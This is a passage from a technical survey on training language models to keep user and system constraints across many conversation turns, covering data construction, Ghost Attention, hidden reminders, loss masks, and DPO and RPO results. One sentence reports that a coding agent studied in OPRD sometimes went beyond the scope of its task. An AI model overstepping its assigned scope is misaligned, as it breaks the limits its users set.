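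The second approach assembles conversations from existing single-turn items. In *LoCt-Instruct*, Sun, Sakai and colleagues (2025) started from a dataset that pairs each of 1,463 texts with about 46 instructions. For each conversation they chose a text, found similar ones, and drew 12 to 16 instructions for each. GPT-4o arranged a selection of these instructions into a logical order, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini turned it into a dialogue. A model then rated the dialogues, and the pipeline discarded those with factual errors or breaks in logic.

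People checked 100 dialogues and found at least one fault in 12.5% of those built from 12 to 16 instructions per text, compared with 25% to 37.5% of those built from fewer or more. Each group had about 25 dialogues, so a difference of 12.5 points could easily be chance. The pipeline produced a benchmark of 271 multiple-choice items that test whether a model can follow a logical sequence of questions. GPT-4o answered 64% of the items entirely correctly, and people answered 74%. Sun and colleagues didn't train a model on such dialogues or include lasting constraints in them.

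Assembling conversations from separate requests may still suit lasting constraints better than it suits conversation in general. Once the builder inserts a standing instruction, later replies depend on the history, even though each request makes sense alone and contains no hint of the instruction. Graf and colleagues joined independently written messages in a similar way, partly to avoid the drift that occurs in simulated conversations.

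In the third approach, self-talk, a model plays both user and assistant, which gives more natural follow-ups. ChatAlpaca did fairly well on Refinement, but UltraChat did badly. Neither result shows whether a model keeps a rule from turn 1. A simulated user who knows about the word limit may mention it, for example by thanking the assistant for being brief. The builder can prevent this by telling the simulated user only the topic and inserting the constraint afterwards.

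### Ghost Attention

The next task is to get replies that obey an instruction from several turns back, written by a model that tends to forget it. Meta's developers published an influential solution for Llama 2 in 2023 and called it Ghost Attention. It adapts an earlier idea, context distillation, in which a model learns to behave without certain instructions as it did with them. The procedure has five steps:

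1. Take an existing conversation with several turns.
2. Choose an instruction for the whole conversation, such as to act as Napoleon.
3. Attach the instruction to every user message and sample a reply from the latest chat model.
4. Delete the instruction from every user message except the first.
5. Train on the result, with the loss set to zero for all tokens from the earlier turns, including the assistant's.

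The instructions concerned hobbies, languages or public figures. Meta combined them at random and shortened half, for example from "Always act as Napoleon from now" to "Figure: Napoleon".

Step 4 creates a mismatch because the conversation no longer contains the text that produced the sampled reply. This is intended for the last reply, since the model has to learn to give the same answer when the instruction is several turns back. But Meta's brief description suggests that the replies in between come from the original conversation, where nobody had asked for Napoleon. If they counted towards the loss, a single example would train the model to ignore the instruction in turn 2 and obey it in turn 6. Step 5 removes that contradiction by masking those replies, although they remain in the context. The description could also mean that the model rewrote every reply with the reminder attached. In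 that case, the earlier replies already comply, and the mask excludes good examples from the loss.

For the evaluation, Meta defined attributes such as a hobby or a name in the first message and asked about them later.

| Turn | Llama 2 without Ghost Attention | With Ghost Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

Meta did not extend this test past turn 20, and all the conversations had fewer than about 4,000 tokens.

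The questions were direct, such as "What is your favorite hobby?", so the latest message indicated what the model had to recall. For constraints without such a cue, like the 80-word limit, the only evidence is a few printed examples in which the model kept answering in haiku or in one sentence, although neither rule was in the training data. Meta didn't report how many conversations it tested, or results for a model trained on the same replies without the deletion or the mask. It also didn't test whether the model would stop following an instruction when asked to. Meta suggested that later work could teach the model to change the instruction during a conversation.

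### Remembered preferences

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, used a hidden reminder to train a model to respect preferences. Their benchmark, PrefEval, has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request. Each pair is written so that an ordinary answer would probably violate the preference, which meets the requirement that the model should be likely to fail without the earlier message. For example, a user might say they dislike jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans.

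A general reminder to consider the user's stated preferences helped much more when the preference was recent. With 10 unrelated turns between a restaurant preference and the request, the reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 7% to 91% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 7% to 45%. With 300 turns between them, neither model exceeded 5% even with the reminder. These models are now old, but the results suggest writing the compliant replies while the history is still short.

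Zhao and colleagues had Mistral-7B write replies with a reminder of the preference in view and no turns between the preference and the request. They then inserted 0, 5 or 10 unrelated turns between the two and trained the model on the resulting conversations. They trained on 80% of the topics and tested on the rest, without any reminder. The trained model followed preferences better than the original model did with any of the prompting methods or with a search system that retrieved the relevant earlier exchanges. The version trained with 10 inserted turns also followed preferences much better at 70 turns than the versions trained with fewer.

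This is the most direct evidence so far that the distance between an instruction and its reply in the training data matters. The target replies were the same in all three versions, so the inserted turns must account for the difference. The model may have learned from them to look further back for preferences, or it may just have had practice with longer inputs.

PrefEval measures adherence by having a judge model decide whether a reply violates the stored preference. But it tests only one reply, at the end of each conversation, so the history never includes repeated violations by the model itself. Every request relates to the stored preference, so the training data contain no cases in which the model should disregard it.

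### Reminders for a teacher model

In both of these methods the model writes a reply $r$ with a reminder $c$ added to the history $h$, then trains on the same reply without it:

$$r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h, c), \qquad L = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid h).$$

More recent methods let the model in training, the student, write the reply without help. A teacher model then reads the same reply with the reminder in view, and its token probabilities become the target. The loss is

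$$L = \sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, r_{<j}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid h, c, r_{<j})\bigr],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's, and $r_{<j}$ is the part of the reply already written. The student learns from its own mistakes at each token, which a finished example reply can't offer.

*MAIGO* (2026) applies this to tasks whose requirements the user reveals gradually. The student sees the full conversation when it writes its final answer, while the teacher sees a version that omits the assistant's earlier replies and restates all the requirements in one block. Because the teacher has a reminder and no faulty drafts, the method addresses both forgotten requirements and attachment to earlier answers. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) also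 uses shortened histories. A model first trains on histories cut down to the relevant turns, where it learns to reason about which turns matter. That reasoning then guides its training on complete histories.

*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applies hidden reminders to coding agents, which work through many steps of editing files and running tests. The student attempts each task without reminders. If the attempt passes the tests, the student trains on its own successful steps. If it fails, the system writes reminders for the teacher, a slightly older copy of the student. A global reminder stays in the teacher's context throughout. A local reminder, tied to something like an error message, appears only for the next step because it could mislead the teacher about later, unrelated steps.

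The same distinction would work for standing and one-off instructions. A builder could show the reply-writing model the word limit at every turn while the limit is active, and the request for French only once.

Two rounds of SFT followed by the reminder stage raised Qwen3.5-4B's average success on three programming benchmarks from 36.6% to 47.9%. The reminder stage accounted for 6.3 of the 11.3 points. Luo and colleagues report no run that trained on successful attempts without the reminders, so it is unclear how much the reminders contributed. A version that weighted successful attempts four times as heavily as the reminders still reached 46.3%. They compared global and local reminders only by showing them to models directly, and did not train a student on one kind alone.

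The trained agent made 222 process errors on 200 validation tasks, instead of 446. In some of these errors, the agent went beyond the scope of its task, which resembles breaking a standing instruction. But none of the reported tests had a user set a rule and check many messages later whether the agent still followed it.

In their experiments, the model followed only 49.3% of the reminders it received after SFT on coding. Training on a further 2,000 examples of following reminders raised this to 77.1%. Anyone who uses hidden reminders to generate data should measure the same rate for the model that will write the replies, since a reminder that the model does not follow produces bad training data.

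### Checking every reply

If the model writing the replies follows the instruction in 90% of them, and its failures are independent, it will follow the instruction throughout only about 53% of six-reply conversations.

The verifier also makes errors. A judge with the same error rates as *SEQUOR*'s judge would accept about 80% of that model's replies, and only about 0.15% of the accepted ones would break the constraint, which is clean enough for training. But only a quarter of six-turn conversations would pass at the first attempt, so discarding every conversation with a rejected reply would be very wasteful. Checking each reply before writing the next, and resampling it if it fails, would be much less wasteful and take about 1.3 attempts per reply.

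Zhao and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it was helpful as well as compliant with the constraint, because a two-word reply can satisfy an 80-word limit and still be useless. They checked 200 of their judge's decisions by hand and found that 5% were wrong.

### Adding one-off instructions

If every instruction in the data stays in force, the model may learn that all instructions do. The data should therefore include each type of constraint both as a standing instruction and as a one-off request. If length limits were always standing and requests for French always one-off, the model could predict how long an instruction lasts from its type, and would then treat "answer this one in under 80 words" as permanent.

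When an instruction applies to only one reply, such as a request to answer one question in French, the verifier should check that the following reply is no longer in French. The next request should be one for which a French reply would be clearly wrong. With an instruction such as "be brief", it is unclear whether the user means it to last, so the builder can leave such cases out of the automatic checks or have people label them first.

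### Loss on every reply or only the last

In ordinary chat data, the context of each reply is the text before it, so one pass through a conversation can train the model on every reply. *One-Pass to Reason* (2025) explains why this fails for models that reason before they answer. The model's reasoning is in its context while it writes a reply, but the software discards that reasoning before the next turn, so no single ordinary sequence has the right context for every reply.

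*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a model for programmers. Training for the version without reasoning computes loss on every reply. Training for the reasoning version computes loss only on the last reply and its reasoning, but the developers split each conversation into up to five examples that end at successive replies. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between characters, also computes loss only on the last reply. *Rufus-Air* (2026) does the same for the multi-turn conversations it uses for reinforcement learning.

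The survey by Li and colleagues lists methods that take opposing approaches to weighting turns in the training loss. One computes the loss over all turns and reportedly produces more coherent replies. Another doubles the weight of the last two rounds, because updates from early turns can cancel those from later, more informative ones. None of these works compares loss masks by how well the trained model keeps a constraint across turns.

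The best loss mask probably depends on whether the earlier replies comply. If the verifier has passed them all, computing the loss on every reply gives the most training signal for the least computation. If nobody has checked them, computing it only on the last reply is safer, as in Ghost Attention. A builder who has checked each reply can mask only the ones that failed.

*ReSURE* (Du, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer version that needs no verifier. It tracks the average loss of examples at each depth of conversation and reduces the weight of any example whose loss is more than one standard deviation above that average. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plain fine-tuning on ShareGPT lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.13 to 6.08, while the weighted version raised it to 7.83. With OpenAssistant data, plain fine-tuning scored 6.20 and the weighted version scored 7.26.

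These are general quality scores, and the method could backfire on lasting constraints. A high loss means the model gave the recorded reply a low probability. If a model no longer follows the word limit and predicts a long answer, it may give a correct short one a low probability. The method would then give less weight to the examples that could correct the model. A verifier can distinguish an unlikely reply from a wrong one, so its verdicts should take priority over the loss.

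### Selecting dialogues and setting their share

The same difficulty affects the selection of whole conversations. Li, Zhang and Ye sorted conversations into 1,000 groups by the content of the user's messages and picked varied ones from each group. They then kept those whose replies stayed on topic, added new information and had the form the question called for. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on 10,000 conversations chosen this way scored 8.16 out of 10 on MT-Eval, compared with 8.00 for a random 10,000 and 8.09 for the full dataset. On TopDial, a test of steering a conversation towards a goal, training on the selected data left the model's score at 7.12, while training on the random sample lowered it to 6.58.

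None of those scores measures lasting constraints. The form check also evaluates each question and answer with minimal context. If a user bans lists and later asks for step-by-step instructions, the check may mark a correct prose answer as a mistake and lower the conversation's score. A builder should therefore apply the constraint verifier first and give the form check the active constraints.

Selecting training conversations seems more useful for removing bad ones than for finding the best. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 ShareGPT conversations chosen for high topic consistency, for low topic consistency, or at random. On the multi-turn Refinement task, the model scored 5.76 when trained on the low-consistency conversations, 6.68 on the high-consistency ones and 6.69 on the random ones.

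The right share of these conversations in the training mixture is still an open question. The LIMA dialogues suggest that a small share may be enough, as do the 2,000 examples that greatly improved reminder-following in *OPRD*. If loss is computed on every reply, six-turn conversations that make up 2% of an otherwise single-turn mixture would supply about 11% of all replies. It would be reasonable to train with a few shares and compare both later-turn compliance and ordinary single-turn scores.

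### A six-turn training example

The following conversation combines these choices. The user is preparing a talk on street trees and wants each answer to end with a one-line summary. The loss column gives the mask value applied to every token in the reply, and user tokens have a value of 0.

| Turn | What the user asks | Active constraints | What the verifier finds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why cities plant plane trees, with every answer from now on to end in a line starting "In short:" | "In short:" line | The line is there | 1 |
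| 2 | How much water a young tree needs | "In short:" line | The line is missing | 0 |
| 3 | The main benefit of shade, with this one answer in capitals for a slide | "In short:" line, capitals | Both are there | 1 |
| 4 | Why roots lift pavements | "In short:" line | The line is there and the capitals have gone | 1 |
| 5 | How a council can prevent this, with the last line to start with "Tip:" from here on | "Tip:" line | The new line has replaced the old one | 1 |
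| 6 | Which species cope best with drought | "Tip:" line | The new line is there and the old one is absent | 1 |

The model that writes the replies sees a hidden reminder of the active constraints at every turn except turn 2, and the builder deletes the reminders before training. In turn 2, the builder leaves the reminder out and keeps a reply that breaks the rule, as an example of a lapse. The builder sets the loss on that reply to 0 so that the model being trained doesn't learn to imitate it. The reply stays in the context, so the reply in turn 3 trains the model to return to the rule after breaking it. Only a minority of conversations should contain such a lapse, and the builder would have to find the right proportion by experiment.

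A model that follows only the latest message could get turns 1 and 5 right, but it would omit the closing line in turns 3, 4 and 6. A model that always obeys the first message would fail in turns 5 and 6, and one that carries the capitals forward would fail in turn 4. The verifier for turn 3 has to ignore case, or it would reject a correct reply for containing "IN SHORT:".

With a last-reply mask and no unfolding, only the reply in turn 6 would contribute to the loss. Unfolding the conversation into five examples, ending at turns 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, would train the same replies as the mask in the table, but the model would process 19 turns of text instead of 6, assuming all turns are equally long.

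## Preference training on replies late in a conversation

Developers can also use verified conversations to build preference pairs for DPO. DPO raised Olmo 3's multi-turn scores without the drop in IFEval scores that SFT caused. Whether DPO teaches a model to keep a constraint depends on how the developer builds each pair and on who wrote the turns before it.

### The loss for a single late reply

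For a reply $r$ at turn $t$, let $d$ be the change in its log-probability since training began:

$$d(r \mid h_t) = \log \pi_\theta(r \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid h_t).$$

The DPO loss, with $r^+$ as the better reply and $r^-$ as the worse one, then shortens to

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,d(r^+ \mid h_t) - d(r^- \mid h_t)\,]\bigr).$$

Suppose the better reply in turn 4 of the heat pump conversation has 70 words and the worse one has 140. The log-probabilities below are invented.

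| Reply | Frozen copy | Model in training | Change $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 words | −92 | −86 | +6 |
| 140 words | −160 | −168 | −8 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the number inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (6 + 8) = 1.4$. Since $\sigma(1.4)$ is about 0.80, the loss is $-\log 0.80$, or about 0.22. Before training, both changes were zero, so the loss was $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If they had been −2 and −16, the loss would still be 0.22, even though the model would have become less likely to write the good reply. A falling loss is not enough to show that training works, so the developer also has to measure how well the model's new replies keep the constraints in later turns.

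The developer can build the pair by sampling several replies to the same history, running the verifier on each, and keeping one that passes and one that fails. The constraint should appear only in an earlier turn, and the two replies should be similar in accuracy and tone so that compliance is the main difference. Even then, a model could lower the loss on many such pairs by always writing shorter answers, so the data also need pairs in which the longer answer is preferred because no limit is active.

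### When the better reply breaks a constraint

When several constraints are active, developers usually count how many each reply satisfies and prefer the reply with the higher count. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* that this can train a model to break some of the constraints. Suppose there are six constraints, A to F. One reply satisfies A, B, C and D, and another satisfies D, E and F. The first is preferred because it satisfies four constraints rather than three, but training on this pair also pushes the model away from a reply that obeyed E and F and towards one that broke them.

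Using only perfect replies as the better ones would avoid this, but perfect replies are hard to get. Huang and colleagues sampled five replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 5,000 queries. They found two replies that met different numbers of constraints for 77% of the queries, but a better reply that was no worse on any constraint for only 63%. They found a perfect reply for 59% of queries with fewer than five constraints and 23% of those with five or more.

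### Reversing the constraints that a reply failed

Their method, Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO), changes the instruction to fit the reply. A language model rewrites each constraint that the chosen reply failed as its opposite, and the reply then satisfies everything. For example, suppose a system message sets three constraints on answers about heating, and the model has written two replies:

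- Reply P has 60 words, ends with a statement and names no brands.
- Reply Q has 130 words, ends with a question and names a brand.

| Original constraint | P | Q | Rewritten so that P is perfect | Rewritten so that Q is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 words | Kept | Broken | Under 80 words | 80 words or more |
| End with a question | Broken | Kept | Do not end with a question | End with a question |
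| Name no brands | Kept | Broken | Name no brands | Name at least one brand |

Ordinary DPO would prefer P, which satisfies two of the three constraints, over Q, which satisfies one, and would also penalise Q's closing question. RPO makes two preference pairs, each with a different rewritten message. P satisfies all three constraints in one message and Q satisfies none. In the other message, Q satisfies all three and P satisfies none.

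Using both pairs also removes the shortcut of writing short answers everywhere. A general shift towards replies like P would lower the loss on one pair and raise it on the other, so the model must use the system message to do well on both.

The loss has one extra term:

$$L_{\text{RPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,d(r^+ \mid \tilde h) - d(r^- \mid \tilde h)\,] - \gamma g\bigr).$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the history with the rewritten constraints, and $g$ is the number of constraints on which the two replies differ. The margin $\gamma g$ requires a wider separation when the replies differ on more constraints. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.05. For P and Q, $g$ is 3, so the margin is 0.15. If the changes in log-probability were again +6 and −8, the number inside $\sigma$ would be 1.25 instead of 1.4, and the loss would be 0.25 instead of 0.22.

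In a manual check of reversals for 500 constraints, 85.2% were perfect and 4.0% had slight errors. The rest failed, either because the reversal was unacceptable (8.4%) or because the constraint had no opposite (2.4%), as with "The target audience is high school girls". One bad reversal turned "Replies must end with an exclamation mark" into a requirement to end with a period, so a reply ending in a question mark would fail both versions. If failures are independent, a pair that needs three reversals has about a 29% chance of at least one failure. The harm is probably smaller than this figure suggests, since most replies without an exclamation mark end with a period.

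### The SysBank conversations

Huang and colleagues wanted constraints that fit a particular assistant, so they started from prompts and descriptions that people had written for custom chatbots. They used GPT-4o-mini to expand these into SysBank, a set of 30,000 system prompts, each with a role, skills and several constraints. One prompt, for an assistant that helps people avoid blame at work, requires it to use the phrase "wise decision-maker" whenever the user mentions a boss.

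The training data came from a subset of 2,500 prompts. GPT-4o-mini played both the assistant and a user with an invented background. The researchers instructed it to ask questions, as the user, that would trigger the constraints. To keep the assistant's replies compliant, they repeated the constraints at the end of the user's message. They had the model revise any reply that satisfied less than 80% of the constraints and ended the conversation if revision failed. This gave 2,440 conversations of up to five turns. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote five new replies at each turn, and GPT-4o-mini judged each reply one constraint at a time.

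SysBank's constraints all come from the system message and stay in force throughout the conversation. The instructions for writing them also exclude any constraint that a judge would need several turns to check. SysBank can therefore train a model to keep obeying a developer's rules, but it has no examples of a user adding, changing or withdrawing a constraint.

Reversing the system message may also have helped train the model to return to an instruction after breaking it. Huang and colleagues rewrite the system message and mention no change to the earlier replies. If those replies stay the same, a message that now demands 80 words or more may precede several short answers. The preferred reply then follows the instruction even though the earlier replies do not.

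### Results for Llama-3.1 8B

The main test was SysBench, which Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built from 500 system messages with five user messages each. Its metrics are the share of constraints satisfied, the share of replies that satisfy all their constraints, and a stability score, which is the average number of consecutive compliant replies starting from turn 1, divided by five. The SysBench average in the table is the mean of these three percentages.

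| Training | Constraints satisfied | Fully compliant replies | Stability | SysBench average | Multi-IF average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 71.9 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 52.1 | 66.6 |
| SFT | 75.7 | 60.8 | 32.7 | 56.4 | 63.2 |
| DPO | 80.6 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| KTO | 80.4 | 68.2 | 41.2 | 63.3 | 68.8 |
| RPO | 83.1 | 71.3 | 47.0 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

RPO raised scores by 15 points on SysBench, which closely resembles its training data, but by only 2.6 points on Multi-IF, which resembles it less. On Multi-IF, DPO brought no improvement and SFT lowered scores by 3.4 points. KTO trains on single replies marked good or bad. For the good ones, Huang and colleagues deleted the failed constraints instead of reversing them, and this version of KTO worked almost as well as RPO on Multi-IF.

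RPO was trained on about 20,000 pairs and DPO on 5,000, but the amount of data doesn't explain RPO's higher SysBench average. RPO still averaged 66.2 with 5,000 pairs, and DPO stayed at 62.5 with 20,000. Removing the margin from RPO had a somewhat larger effect than reducing its data, lowering its score to 65.5, so reversal alone accounts for about two-thirds of RPO's advantage over DPO.

The benefit of reversal seems to come mostly from pairs that differ on several constraints. When Huang and colleagues trained on 5,000 RPO pairs that differed on one constraint, the average was 63.4, barely above DPO's. With pairs that differed on three or more, it was 65.7. They suggest that large differences protect against mistakes by the judge. A single wrong verdict can swap the preferred and rejected replies in a pair that differs on one constraint, but not in a pair that differs on three.

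### Better compliance or better persistence

A model could score higher on these benchmarks by following constraints better at every turn, without becoming any better at keeping them as the conversation goes on. SysBench's stability score appears to measure persistence, but it also rises when replies improve in general. If each reply complied with probability $p$, independently of the others, stability would be

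$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}.$$

The share of fully compliant replies rose from 55.9% to 71.3%. Under this formula, that would raise stability from 23.9% to 40.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Measured stability rose from 28.6% to 47.0%, a gain of 18.4 points. Improvement in single replies can therefore account for all but 1.8 points of the measured gain, and that difference is within the margin of error for 500 conversations.

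On Multi-IF, which reports scores at each turn, Llama-3.1 8B's score fell by 16.7 points from turn 1 to turn 3 before training and by 16.9 after RPO. Here too, training seems to have raised scores overall without helping the model keep constraints across turns, but the drop does not measure forgetting alone.

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) starts each conversation with a request from IFEval and adds one constraint in each of the next two turns. A language model and human reviewers removed conflicting constraints. The model under test writes all the replies, and its score at turn 3 covers every constraint since turn 1. That score is the average of four numbers, which are the share of constraints satisfied and the share of conversations in which all of them are satisfied, each under a strict and a lenient check.

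The second part falls as constraints accumulate, even if the model follows each constraint as reliably as before. Suppose the first request has one constraint, and the model satisfies each constraint with the same probability $q$ at every turn. The score is then $q$ at turn 1 and $(q + q^3)/2$ at turn 3, a fall of $(q - q^3)/2$. The last two columns below use each model's turn 1 score as $q$.

| Model | Fall before training | Fall after RPO | Expected without forgetting, before | Expected without forgetting, after RPO |
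|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.7 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 15.8 | 16.3 | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 25.2 | 21.1 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 21.7 | 16.8 | 11.1 | 10.6 |

For Llama-3.1 8B, the growing number of constraints could explain nearly all of the fall, so there was little forgetting for RPO to correct on this measure. The calculation is rough, because some first requests contain several constraints and some types are harder than others. But *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) supports the same reading, as it found that compliance falls similarly whether more instructions are added to a single message or arrive turn by turn.

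The Qwen models' scores, by contrast, fell much further than the calculation predicts, and RPO removed 4 to 5 points of the fall while hardly changing the turn 1 score. The models may have become better at keeping constraints or at combining old ones with new ones. "Level, not persistence" therefore fairly describes the Llama results but not RPO in general.

He and colleagues also measured forgetting more directly, as the share of constraints satisfied in one turn and broken in a later one. For most models, this share was higher from turn 1 to turn 2 than from turn 2 to turn 3. Models treating instructions as one-off would produce this early loss, but so would a mixture of easy and hard constraints, because models tend to break the hard ones first.

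Both benchmarks use short conversations. Jia and colleagues criticise tests with a fixed number of turns as prone to saturation. In SysBench, 549 of the 2,500 user messages also conflict with the system message, which the model should follow instead, so a high score doesn't show that the model would let users withdraw their own rules. A better test of RPO would set one constraint in turn 1, add no others, and check whether the model follows it at every turn up to turn 20 or 50.

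### Worse replies that ignore the conversation

*Parrot* uses preference pairs to teach a different skill, interpreting user messages that make sense only in context. Sun and colleagues selected 10,000 such messages and had ChatGPT write three kinds of bad reply to each. For "neglect", ChatGPT answered without seeing the history. For "hallucination", it guessed what a word such as "it" referred to and answered accordingly. For "misunderstanding", it treated an irrelevant part of the history as the subject. This gave 30,000 pairs for DPO.

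| Training | MT-Bench turn 1 | MT-Bench turn 2 | MT-Bench++ turns 3–5 | MT-Bench++ turns 6–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.15 | 6.46 | 6.51 | 6.63 |
| SFT, then these pairs | 7.18 | 6.90 | 7.06 | 6.72 |

Scores hardly changed on the first turn but rose by about half a point out of 10 on turns 2 to 5, as expected if the model had learned to use the history better. However, the gain nearly disappeared on turns 6 to 8, and the scores measure general quality. Training with each kind of bad reply alone raised the eight-turn score by a similar amount (0.13 to 0.17 points), and training with all three raised it by 0.29.

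For standing instructions, the worse reply in each preference pair should be generated from the same history with only the constraint deleted, as in the deletion test for auditing data. If ChatGPT were given no history, its reply might be off topic, and the model being trained could learn to prefer on-topic replies regardless of length.

### Human judgements of consistency

Human annotators can compare replies on qualities that a program can't check. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people compared two replies at the end of a conversation. Models had rewritten the assistant's earlier turns, and the annotators saw only the rewritten versions. Both replies therefore had the same visible history, and the annotators judged only the final turn.

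According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had annotators write system prompts, talk to the models and judge how consistently the models followed the prompts over the conversation. One prompt sets up a meal planner for busy families that must plan two or three days at a time, use leftovers for the second day, and assume three days if the user doesn't choose. An annotator who judges the whole conversation can notice if the planner stops using leftovers after, say, the fourth question.

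It is harder to turn that observation into a training signal, since a judgment of the whole conversation doesn't identify which reply broke the constraint. Meta used the data to train the reward model, to select sampled replies, and for both SFT and DPO, so it is also hard to tell how much the data improved consistency.

### Losses over whole conversations

Comparing whole conversations with DPO runs into a mathematical problem. DPO assumes that the reward for a reply can be written as

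$$u(h, r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(r \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid h)} + \beta \log Z(h),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal model and $Z(h)$ is a constant for each history that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(h)$ for a language model, but two replies to the same history have the same one, so it cancels when their rewards are subtracted. Two conversations have different histories from turn 2 onwards, and their constants don't cancel.

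Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, avoid this by changing what keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Their method, DMPO, limits the change in how often the model reaches each combination of history and reply, which leaves one constant for all histories. It then normalises for the number of turns, so that the constant cancels even when one conversation is longer. With $T^+$ and $T^-$ turns in the better and worse conversations, the loss is

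$$L_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T^+} \phi(t, T^+)\, d(r_t^+ \mid h_t^+) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T^-} \phi(t, T^-)\, d(r_t^- \mid h_t^-)\Bigr),$$

$$\phi(t,T) = \delta^{\,t-1}\,\frac{1-\delta^{\,T-t+1}}{1-\delta^{\,T}}.$$

The discount $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weight $\phi$ falls with every turn. In a six-turn conversation with $\delta = 0.9$, the first reply has weight 1, the fourth 0.42 and the sixth 0.13. Even as $\delta$ approaches 1, the last of $T$ replies gets only $1/T$ of the first one's weight. This weighting is poorly suited to standing instructions, since a lapse in turn 6 would count least.

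Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on agents that shop online, run simulated science experiments and do household tasks in a text-based world. With Llama-2-7B-Chat and noisy examples of failure, DMPO had a higher shopping score than DPO (0.666 versus 0.641) but one lower household score (0.433 versus 0.474). None of these tasks measures whether an agent keeps a user's rule about its replies.

REFUEL, from Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, keeps the shared history and still takes later turns into account. The current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. It writes two replies there, $r$ and $r'$, and continues the conversation separately from each. A reward model scores the two finished conversations as $R$ and $R'$, and training reduces

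$$L_{\text{REFUEL}} = \Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,[\,d(r \mid h) - d(r' \mid h)\,] - (R - R')\Bigr)^2.$$

The reference for $d$ is the model from the previous round of training, and $\eta$ controls how far the new model moves from it. Because the two conversations first differ at a single reply, the unknown constant cancels, and the difference in final scores is an unbiased estimate of how much the choice of reply affected the score. If an overlong answer in turn 2 tends to cause more overlong answers later, REFUEL can penalise the turn 2 answer for those too.

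### Histories the model did not write

Gao and colleagues designed REFUEL to correct a mismatch between training and use. The conversation histories in preference data usually come from another model or an older version of the same model, but in use the model continues from its own replies. A model trained on this data can respond well to the recorded histories and still be unprepared for the ones it produces.

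A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a model keeps a word limit 95% of the time after a compliant reply and only 20% of the time after a lapse. A test with compliant fixed histories would report 95%. In the model's own conversations, compliance at turn $t$ follows

$$a_{t+1} = 0.95\,a_t + 0.20\,(1 - a_t),$$

which falls from 95% at turn 1 to 81% at turn 10. Pairs with clean histories can raise the 95%, but they never show the model how to recover. Raising the 95% to 98% would bring turn 10 to about 92%, and so would raising the 20% to 60%. Recovery does appear to be weak in practice. In Multi-IF, o1-preview and o1-mini recovered best, and they corrected only about a quarter of the constraints they had previously failed.

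Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways and ran each version in five-turn conversations with a simulated user. GPT-4 then compared each version's replies with those of the original model. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that each trained version won.

| Method | Earlier replies in training | Replies compared | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
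| DPO on the last turn | Recorded | Recorded | 51.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO on the last turn | Recorded | The model's own | 56.2 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO on the last turn | The model's own | The model's own | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REFUEL | The model's own | The model's own | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

For DPO, comparing the model's own replies helped most, and using its own history added 2 points. Two other training methods gained 2.7 and 3.7 points from the same change. The closest comparison for REFUEL is a version that also scored finished conversations but started from recorded histories. That version won 54.2% on average and 54.6% at turn 5. With 500 test conversations, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single gap. These comparisons measured general quality, not compliance with a standing instruction.

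SysBench offers some evidence that the mismatch matters less in short conversations. Qin and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with correct ones and measured how much later replies improved. The gain was clearer when the user's questions built on earlier answers, while for independent questions, which are common under a standing instruction, the change was no larger than random variation. VerIFY found much larger effects from bad examples, but its histories contained up to 49 lapses in a row.

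RPO meets this standard only in part. Llama wrote the replies being compared, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the histories, and Huang and colleagues stopped conversations with serious lapses. A developer could keep the DPO loss and change only the source of the history. The current model would answer prewritten user messages up to turn $t$, with any lapses left in place, and then write five candidates for the next reply. A verifier would pick one compliant and one non-compliant candidate, and the developer would repeat the process with the updated model.

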